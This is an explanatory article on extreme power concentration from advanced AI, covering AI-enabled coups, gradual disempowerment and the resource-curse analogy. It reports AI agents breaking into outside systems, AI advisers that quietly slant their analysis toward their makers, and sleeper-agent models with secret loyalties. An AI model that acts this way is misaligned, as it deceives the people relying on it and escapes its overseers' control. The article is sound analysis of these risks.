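# Extreme power concentration as a risk from advanced AI

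## What extreme power concentration means and who warns of it

Extreme power concentration is a state in which artificial intelligence enables a very small group of people to make the decisions that matter, and nobody else can contest those decisions or remove the group. Some researchers think advanced AI could bring this about within decades, perhaps sooner. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Much of the detailed argument comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, and Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI.

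People who warn of extreme power concentration worry mostly about AI that works as its owners want. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or operators intend, and a system that pursues other goals is misaligned. If misaligned systems seized power for themselves, that would be an AI takeover, which is the older and more widely discussed fear. Solving alignment would not prevent people from using AI to seize power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) points out that the capabilities that would let a misaligned AI take over could let whoever controls an aligned one do the same.

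### Two definitions

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when AI enables one actor or a few to acquire power, those actors use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that no one can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

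The definition in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* is shorter. A small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future.

The two definitions mostly cover the same scenarios, but they differ in some cases. A worldwide dictatorship that collapsed after ten years would meet the 80,000 Hours definition but not Stead and Hobbs's, which requires entrenchment. A country that permanently dominated all others while its own citizens kept voting could meet Stead and Hobbs's definition, since a country can be an "actor", but not the 80,000 Hours one, since its decisions would not be made by a handful of people. A coup in a single state, even a very powerful one, is not enough for 80,000 Hours, because no institution today makes all the important decisions. Torges defines a "small" group as fewer than 25 people, who can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and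 whom no one can remove.

Extreme power concentration would go far beyond present inequality, because the ordinary checks on power would no longer work. Stead and Hobbs grant that repressive regimes and severe inequality already cause widespread harm and death. 80,000 Hours counts over 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion in countries without free and fair elections. But more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company's revenue equals even 1% of it. Walmart, the largest company by revenue in that count, comes to about 0.6%, and this overstates its share because revenue includes the cost of everything Walmart buys in. Monopolists still answer to courts and can lose to a competitor, and dictators still depend on generals and eventually die.

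### The argument in five premises

1. **Large undertakings, and the holding of power itself, have always needed many cooperating people.** The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, by 80,000 Hours' figures. Rulers need a coalition too: Stead and Hobbs list military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom may turn on the person at the top. People whose help is necessary can withhold it.

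2. **AI can replace those people.** Earlier machines took over one kind of work at a time, whereas AI could take over many at once. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers, taken together, gave even odds that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The same researchers gave even odds of full automation of labour only by 2116. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the gap of almost seventy years is a reason to treat both dates as soft.

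3. **A few may hold the best AI.** Frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most capable models of their time, are few because the work costs so much; 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for training one model, Grok-4. The supply chain is narrow as well. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, draws a contrast with the computers of the 1970s: AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. Open-weight models pull the other way, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run them.

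4. **An intelligence explosion could widen the leader's advantage.** The term means rapid progress that feeds itself, because AI does the research that improves AI. A developer who got there first, even by months, might pull far ahead of everyone else. It might end in superintelligence, AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The median researcher in the survey put the chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level AI at 20%.

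5. **Existing checks assume a human workforce.** Constitutions, elections, strikes and the conscience of soldiers all grew up in a world that runs on human labour and in which abilities are fairly even. 80,000 Hours doubts that they would hold once one side commands millions of tireless AI workers.

If all five are true, a small group could gain power without many people's help and keep it without their consent. The premises about history are less likely to be wrong than the forecasts, and much depends on who holds the best systems. If AI replaced most labour while everyone had equally good AI, workers would lose bargaining power, but no single group would be far more powerful than the rest. An intelligence explosion matters mainly because it could create a lead that competitors cannot close. Without an intelligence explosion, high costs might still limit the number of leaders, though probably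 not to as few as 25 people.

### Bengio's warnings, 2017 to 2026

Bengio made an early version of the case in 2017, when he told Axios that the centralisation of wealth, power and capability in the big technology companies was "dangerous for democracy". The article was headlined *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*, but when asked about a breakup he said, more mildly, that governments should enforce antitrust law. His argument rested on increasing returns. More data and more customers give a company a lead that is hard to overcome, the best laboratories attract the best scientists, and wealth then turns into power. This argument about monopoly would hold even if AI had not improved since 2017.

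In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio (2023) warned that a few people in control of superhuman AI would gain "a level of power never before seen in human history". He also thought concentrated power would make accidents with AI more likely. He argued that dictators act too confidently on one reading of the world, like machine-learning systems that settle on a single best-fitting explanation, while democracies weigh several, like systems that average over many. He added that an authoritarian regime will attend to its own survival before it attends to dangers for everyone else. The machine-learning comparison is only an analogy, and he offered no record of how the two kinds of government have handled dangerous technology.

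Licences for developers and limits on the open release of powerful models would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and criminals. But in the essay Bengio also worried that they would leave those systems with a few laboratories, whose leaders "may wield dangerously excessive power". He proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories, funded largely by governments and spread over several democracies, that would build defensive AI and share progress with one another. If one of the democracies fell, the others would have AI of comparable strength. He wanted the laboratories to keep much of their research secret, so the plan would depend heavily on the rules that bound them.

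In a 2024 CNBC interview quoted by Futurism, Bengio said that very few organisations and countries could afford to build the most advanced systems. He expected a concentration of economic power that could harm markets, political power that could harm democracy, and military power that could harm geopolitical stability. In December 2025, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divided the new catastrophic risks into three: weak actors could use AI to cause chaos, strong actors could use it to concentrate power, and humans could lose control to rogue AIs. Bengio argues that societies will flourish alongside the technology only if they recognise that these risks are global and treat AI as a global public good.

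Bengio continued to warn about concentrated power in 2026, but later in the year he put more emphasis on loss of control. At a summit in Copenhagen, in remarks transcribed by CEO Interviews, he listed "a few bad options" for who controls AI, among them a few chief executives and two governments. He said economies may soon depend on AI as they now depend on oil, and that two countries that controlled it would "call the shots". By September, companies had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that act on their own, had broken into outside systems. Bengio described such autonomous action as the central threat in an interview with the news agency AFP, which appears in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He added that AI which forms a personal bond with people and persuades them could have sweeping consequences for democracies. His address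 to the United Nations Security Council a week later, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, opens with the same incidents. In an October open letter to researchers at the frontier companies, Bengio (2026) rejected a claim he attributes to each American firm, that it must win the race because it alone would deploy the technology morally.

Bengio also told the Security Council that governments should license frontier AI as they license nuclear power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*. In 2023 he had worried about the side effects of licensing but had not ruled it out. He had asked that the remaining laboratories have a mission and a form of governance that keep their power in check. Licensing without that condition would reduce one of his three risks and increase another.

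### The 80,000 Hours profile

80,000 Hours publishes profiles of world problems to help readers choose what to work on. Its first page on this subject, *AI-enabled power grabs*, dates from April 2025 and drew largely on a Forethought paper about coups. It described three ways people who want to rule could take power: AI developers could seize control, someone could turn a military's AI against the state, or political leaders could use AI to crush their challengers.

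In December 2025 Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the coup paper, replaced it with a much longer and wider profile. People who deliberately seize power are now one dynamic of three:

- **Power grabs.** The main case is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group of humans seizes control of a state with AI doing work that once needed many supporters. The plotters might rely on secret loyalties, hidden dispositions of AI systems to serve one person or group while they appear to serve their stated purpose.
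- **Economic forces.** Some actors could grow so rich that they sway existing institutions or simply bypass them. This overlaps with gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power.
- **Epistemic interference.** Most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests, whether through deliberate manipulation or because events move too fast.

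Hadshar treats them together because each makes the others easier. Wealth buys the political influence that prepares the way for a power grab, control of a government brings control over information, and a confused public doesn't resist either one. The experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's post about the profile, emphasizes the third because it might have an early point of no return and because Hadshar found surprisingly little analysis of how it would work in practice.

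80,000 Hours judges problems by their scale, their neglectedness and how solvable they are. It calls the scale of this one potentially very large, because several of the mechanisms seem "decently likely" and almost everyone would lose their political voice. Its clearest rating is for neglectedness. Plenty of people work against ordinary concentrations of power, but as of September 2025 the organisation knew of only a few dozen working on the AI-driven kind, fewer of them full time, and of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. It gives no firm answer on solvability because so few people have tried anything. Almost everyone has an interest in prevention, including most of today's powerful people, who could lose out to a rival, and audits that look for hidden loyalties in AI models seem feasible. But the economic pressures may be too strong, and people in authority could remove safeguards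 that got in their way.

The 80,000 Hours profile ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but it advises most readers to bear the risk in mind and not work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. 80,000 Hours labels the profile "exploratory", and Hadshar describes it as an interim overview of a subject on which no consensus exists. Some of Hadshar's colleagues worry about a single ruler, while others worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. They also differ on whether they fear the head of an AI company or a head of state.

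### Why the harm would be great and lasting

Hadshar gives considerable weight to the intuition that handing the future to a handful of people is wrong, and that most people would oppose it. Hadshar writes in the profile that the more specific arguments feel "more brittle".

One concern is that concentrated power could end in tyranny. Democracies restrain small groups of extremists because a government needs broad support, and rulers who did not need it have committed many of the worst atrocities. The Khmer Rouge killed a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Hadshar expects that people willing to seize power would often have other bad traits. Even better people might not stay good, because once their position was secure, they would face no consequences for setting aside other people's interests when inconvenient.

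Even under kind rulers, humanity could miss out on a much better future. Nearly everyone would still lack a say, which some moral philosophies count as a harm in itself, and fewer values and ways of life would survive. Moral progress might also stall, since it has depended on people who disagree and experiment. The profile gives the example of Roman or Victorian moral blind spots becoming permanent policy. Hadshar concedes that rulers who cared about finding out what is right might reflect more than a divided world would, though they would draw on a narrow range of experience.

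Those who warn of this danger say that, unlike past tyrannies, it might never end. Stead and Hobbs consider how AI would affect the usual ways rulers fall. Generals and ministers can topple a leader, but not if loyal AI systems have replaced them. Strikes achieve nothing when nobody needs the labour, and an automated army would not hesitate to fire on crowds that rise up. Values built into AI systems could persist indefinitely, even after a dictator dies or a society changes its mind. As a last resort, foreign rivals can remove a regime, as Vietnam did when its invasion drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, but a single worldwide regime would have no foreign rivals.

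How long the harm would last therefore depends on how far automation goes. A regime that still needed human engineers, soldiers or taxpayers would still be vulnerable to some of the pressures that constrained past regimes, and one that still faced a rival of similar strength could lose to it. Even with such a rival, 80,000 Hours suggests, one state might extort permanent recognition of its rule from the others if AI let states make commitments they could never break.

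## The view that a small group could seize power with AI

Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs the cooperation of many people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could end that dependence, even in established democracies. 80,000 Hours drew on this Forethought paper for its first page on the subject.

### Why coups are rare in democracies

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Coups tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy, and seldom in stable democracies. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, because soldiers who think the coup will succeed have little reason to resist.

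Soldiers often refuse to help seize power, and officials can refuse too. In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line carried out the order, but by then it had become a public crisis. Refusal seldom stops an illegal order outright, but it makes the order slower to carry out, more visible and less certain to succeed. In a mature democracy, a plotter has to expect many people to refuse.

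Davidson and colleagues consider what happens once AI outperforms the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can also run robots that replace soldiers. AI systems were far from this when they wrote in April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power, and they think the most likely plotter would start out wanting something more modest. Their argument doesn't depend on a single company dominating AI, though they think that would make matters much worse. It also doesn't depend on alignment succeeding, because a plotter who wrongly trusted misaligned systems might still use them to take power, at least until the systems took it for themselves.

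### Three things that raise the risk

Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only those leaders, a property Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Because everyone is in a hurry, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots will then carry out illegal orders in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when they were delivered.

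Proponents of this view expect pressure in the other direction, especially for military systems, which will get a lot of scrutiny. But leaders have real authority, and it is hard to specify when an AI system should stop deferring to it. For example, if a president and a court disagree about what the constitution allows, it may be unclear which of them a robot should obey. Human soldiers face the same question, but each soldier decides individually, so a commander can't be sure how many will comply. Thousands of robots with the same training would probably all make the same choice.

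Loyal AI would also be useful to a ruler in civilian offices. Governments don't fully use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce the law selectively against opponents and watch far more people, without relying on civil servants who might resign or talk to journalists.

A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the people who rely on the system don't know it is there. Davidson and colleagues give the example of autonomous military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. They think the head of a leading AI company is the most likely beneficiary, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government could be one too. If many institutions relied on a few underlying systems, one compromised system could do damage in all of them.

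There is less evidence that AI systems could be given secret loyalties. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. But Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expect this to change as AI does more of the work of building AI. Detection may also improve. They worry most about cases where auditors have much weaker AI than the company, or see too little of the model and its training data to tell whether it has a secret loyalty.

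A few people could also keep the strongest AI systems to themselves. Rising costs or a government takeover could shrink the already small number of frontier AI companies, and an intelligence explosion could put one of them far ahead. Its chief executive or a senior official might then restrict access, citing security. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its own research, then all its other jobs, and builds huge numbers of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make small attack drones and takes over the capital.

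Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice. In this scenario the factories are also in plain view, but they switch from civilian to military production too fast for anyone to stop them. A government that monitored what the factories could make, and not only what they were making, would have a long warning. Exclusive access to advanced AI could also help a politician who had no robots. With better strategy and propaganda than anyone else, the politician might win landslides and could then use those majorities to dismantle the courts and the legislature step by step.

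Exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. A head of state with far better strategic advice than the opposition has a better chance of getting loyal systems into the army, and a company leader with better AI than the auditors has a better chance of deceiving them. A chief executive who has replaced the staff with obedient AI has also removed the people most likely to notice and report a secret loyalty. These dangers would be greatest in a single national AI project, because no rival of similar strength could check its systems and the army would depend on it for everything. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a project could have benefits, such as less racing between companies and better protection against theft, but they would avoid one unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

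### How much labour one company could command

The idea that AI could stand in for a plotter's missing supporters depends partly on sheer numbers. Davidson and colleagues estimate how many human workers the largest AI company could match in 2030. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Computing power.** The research group Epoch AI projects that the largest company could have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Each performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and the authors assume 40% utilisation. That gives 8 × 10^22 operations a second, which they round to 10^23.
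2. **The brain.** Estimates of the computation a human brain does range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.
3. **Copies.** If AI gets as much done per operation as a brain, dividing the first figure by the second gives between 1 million and 10 billion copies, each thinking at human speed.
4. **Hours.** A year has 8,760 hours, and the average American worker works about 1,800 of them. A copy that never stops does the work of almost five people, so the total comes to between 5 million and 50 billion workers.

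The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, entirely because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. About 20 million people worldwide work full time in research and development. One company would have 2,500 times that number of researchers at the top of the range and a quarter of that number at the bottom. The lower figure would be formidable in a single field such as weapons design but would not give the company an overwhelming advantage everywhere. The authors favour the upper end because they think recent AI progress makes the lower estimates of the brain's computation more plausible, and because they expect AI to help get more out of each chip.

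The estimate rests on several assumptions besides that one. Someone has to build and power the chips, one company has to control them, and AI has to equal people in output per operation by 2030. The company would also have to use all of its computing power to run workers, with none left for training new models or serving customers, and a billion copies would have to be as useful as a billion employees. Davidson and colleagues note that a company might run fewer, more capable systems instead, but only if those were more useful. The estimate also leaves out delays that extra thinking can't remove, such as the time it takes to build a factory or run a physical experiment.

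### Which routes look most likely

Davidson and colleagues call the risk "alarmingly high" but don't estimate its probability. In a post dated 26 November 2026 and linked to Forethought's newsletter, Torges puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, this implies a little under 12%.

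Presidents and other national leaders figure in most of that 23%. Torges gives the most weight to two possibilities: that an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and that an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8%. The main obstacle to these is the company's own government, which can see the company's power growing and is strong enough to step in.

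These are one person's judgements. Torges combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gave wide ranges. The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total. The ranking differs in emphasis from the coup paper, which gives company executives at least as much attention as presidents. Much of the difference depends on whether governments can stop companies.

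In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects every country's military to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run forces. The leading AI companies are currently within a few months of one another, so a government that falls out with one can turn to another that is nearly as good. If an intelligence explosion put one company years ahead, its government might have no comparable AI to resist it with.

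### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government tried to force Anthropic, the frontier AI company that makes the Claude models, to change its terms of use. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude in military operations since 2024, according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the later appeals opinion, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, but the company refused.

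In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that allows the government to restrict or exclude suppliers that could expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which the company argued was hard to reconcile with the supposed danger.

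Hegseth had acted under two laws, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026), so the dispute went to two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with it. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the designation was reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

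On one reading, the dispute supports Torges. A private company tried to set conditions on how an elected government's armed forces could use a tool they relied on, and the government cut it off within weeks. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. MeriTalk reported that when the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A government that worries about secret loyalties would want the power to drop a supplier it doesn't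 trust.

The same events can also look like an executive gaining control over AI. The two uses Anthropic had ruled out, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, are among those that would matter most to a leader who wanted to stay in power. The legal blog Notice & Comment observed that the department could have wound down its contracts through ordinary procurement channels but turned to a rarely used security law instead. The appeals court majority sided with Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, and called the chance that overly constrained models might shut down during an operation a "deeply sobering prospect". Davidson and colleagues want AI systems that refuse to take part in a coup, but a commander would see any system that may refuse an order as unreliable, whatever its reasons.

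On either reading, the case leaves open whether a government could stop a company that was trying to take power. Anthropic refused openly and had no robots or factories to resist with. The government took away its own business and some of its contractors' business, which fell far short of halting the company's research. The case is also mixed evidence about the executive. "Any lawful use" would not cover an outright coup, which is illegal, but it might cover much of the surveillance and selective enforcement that can prepare the way for one. Lin's ruling shows that a court could still overrule the president and the defence secretary on part of the dispute.

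### Safeguards, and whether a leader could remove them

Davidson and colleagues think countermeasures could bring the risk down to very low levels. They would begin with rules in a company's contracts with governments and in the documents that set out how its models should behave. AI systems should obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI, and not serve one party's interests when they work for the state. No one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Several officials might have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, or each officer might control only a few. More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that such weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

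Someone still has to decide what a rule means in a hard case. If AI systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power. If the systems defer completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpret the text for themselves, they may act on loopholes no one foresaw. Davidson and colleagues offer no simple solution, but recommend testing the rules and the models in advance on a very large number of unusual cases.

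Audits would look for secret loyalties that ordinary testing had missed. Under this proposal, independent auditors would have full access to a model's internals and training data, and security would hold even against a company's most senior executives. However, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House in September 2026 that leaves audits to the companies' own boards, with no public authority to receive the reports or impose sanctions. A board might well catch a disloyal engineer, but it offers less protection against a chief executive who dominates it.

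Militaries should also buy AI from several independent companies, so that one compromised supplier could not bring down the state. The same applies to the AI that designs the weapons, since two arms makers that rely on the same AI company would share its weaknesses. Legislators from all the major parties should know what the strongest systems can do. If a capability in strategy or persuasion is too dangerous to publish, Davidson and colleagues would give trusted outsiders, including legislators, the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Several public bodies should oversee military capabilities, but only a few people should be able to use them.

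The obvious objection is that a leader powerful enough to stage a coup could first remove these safeguards. The paper accepts that this is true of many of them, but argues that some would be hard for one person to remove. A government can't rewrite a company's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing information and influence. It would also be harder to justify removing a safeguard that worked well and had few drawbacks.

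The Anthropic dispute complicates the point about contracts, because Hegseth could not rewrite the company's terms but could punish it for keeping them. A poorer company might have given in. Having several suppliers protects a state from a disloyal company, but it also lets a leader choose the supplier with the loosest terms.

Davidson and colleagues also offer replies that depend less on contracts. They suspect that many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy chance, so safeguards could prevent most attempts even if a determined leader could dismantle them. They also argue that almost everyone, including today's leaders, has reason to support strong protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to take over. That reason weakens for anyone who begins to expect to be in that position. Davidson and colleagues want the safeguards in place by the time AI can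 give real help to a coup.

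## The view that most people could lose power without a seizure

Some researchers think most people could lose their influence without a coup, while elections continue and the law stays in force. Safeguards against a coup would do little to prevent this gradual disempowerment, because it would come from many ordinary decisions to use AI instead of a person, each of which makes sense to whoever makes it.

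### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It puts more weight on these systems' dependence on people, without whom none of them can run. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

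Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money by working, so companies make what workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to wages and people would have less say over what the economy produces. Companies would find it hard to resist handing work to AI, since one that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to overtake. People might still live comfortably on investments or state payments while a growing part of the economy served purposes other than theirs. In a harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though total output is rising fast.

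Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this dependence is a large part of why states came to offer schooling and political rights. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens educated and content, and one with automated police would not have to worry that officers might refuse an order. If AI also drafted the laws, they could become too complicated for citizens to follow without its help.

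The paper also makes an argument about culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined the communities that held them tended to die out. If AI systems wrote and selected much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without that limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out the persona in other companies' AI. The harm was small, and the example is weak evidence for so large a claim.

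These systems can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can run the other way just as easily. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway both policy and public attitudes, and companies that grew rich by replacing workers could do the same. Repairing one system can also weaken another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people will rely on a state that no longer depends on them.

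David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but the huge new source of wealth that followed mostly benefited other people. English kings also went from absolute power to a ceremonial role. The aristocrats are the better example, because a civil war and a revolution helped to reduce the kings' power. In both cases, though, power passed to a larger number of people, so the parallel shows that an elite can lose power without a seizure but not that everyone else can.

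The paper describes mechanisms and gives no dates or probabilities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while a good part of the work still required people, those people would keep some of their leverage.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future AI economy with countries whose governments get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. Such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A ruler funded by oil or minerals gains little by building schools. Drago and Laine expect governments to behave the same way once AI companies pay most of the taxes.

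Countries with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had each lived under one autocrat since the 1970s and had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they have reason to fear a revolt.

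Norway did better than either. It was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strong democracies did not.

AI differs from oil in ways that could make the curse worse. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state still needs people to work the wells, staff the ministries and guard the ruler, but AI and robots could eventually do all of these jobs. AI surveillance could also detect a revolt early, which would remove the threat that seems to have helped Omanis.

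The comparison may also be too gloomy. The United States and many other countries that will tax AI companies are already democracies with varied economies, much as Norway was before it found oil. Drago and Laine answer that few states are as well governed as Norway and that freedom has declined worldwide for 19 years in a row. Menaldo rejects the resource curse altogether, arguing that bad institutions came first and left some countries dependent on oil and minerals. If that is right, AI revenue need not corrupt a well-run country. But Norway still needed its citizens' work after it found oil, so its success can't show how a democracy would fare if it no longer needed that work.

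Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and mining about a third of the Democratic Republic of Congo's, yet Norway is among the richest countries in the world and Congo among the poorest. If the share of revenue from AI companies rose, that would show that a government had become more dependent on them, but not how it would treat its citizens.

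### The Apex AI scenario

80,000 Hours uses an invented company, Apex AI, to show how influence could pass to a few people without a coup. In 2029 Apex's AI becomes as good at AI research as human scientists, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government fears that China will take the lead because of its industry, so it merges all American AI development into one secret project under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

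By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, control of 60% of the computing power used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. Those models run on Apex systems that subtly favour Apex, and nobody outside has AI good enough to notice. By 2035, the US economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox could seize the council outright, but they already get the decisions they want.

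This story involves some wrongdoing. Apex's slanted systems closely resemble the secret loyalties that a plotter might use, and the government creates the single national project that makes them so dangerous. But nobody cancels an election or defies a court, so soldiers, judges and voters never have an obvious moment to resist.

The scenario depends heavily on epistemic interference, which keeps the public from seeing what is going on. The most obvious form is secrecy, which companies and governments may use to hide a bid for power. They also have legitimate reasons for it, because it can be hard to describe what an AI system can do without revealing sensitive information. Rapid change could also leave the public uninformed, even if nobody intended it. If AI changed the world from month to month, only people with the best systems could keep up, and elections every few years would come too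 late to have much influence.

People may also come to rely on AI advisers to understand events. If the advisers favour the companies that built them, whether by design or because nobody checked how training had shaped them, a large part of the public will come to favour those companies too. In the scenario, citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, and most of the advisers run on Apex or Paradox models and argue for it persuasively. Someone with superior AI could also design a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress, including money and expert help for re-election.

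80,000 Hours is unsure how well any of this would work, and suggests that people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion. Competition would also help, because someone who can consult advisers from five independent companies is harder to mislead than someone with only two to choose from, both with a stake in the answer.

### One economy outgrowing the rest

Apex's America triples its output while everyone else stands still. A simple calculation, purely illustrative, shows where a lasting gap in growth would lead. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of world output and grows 30% a year while the others grow 3%. After *t* years its share is

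0.25 × 1.30^*t* ÷ (0.25 × 1.30^*t* + 0.75 × 1.03^*t*)

| Years | Share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 25 | 99% |

The leader's share of output reaches 99% after about 24.5 years. In that time, the other countries' output doubles, while the leader's grows more than 600-fold.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a reason growth rates might differ so much. Today a country can't use its output to make more workers quickly. With advanced AI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce still more output. Growth would then keep speeding up, and larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly, as the article acknowledges.

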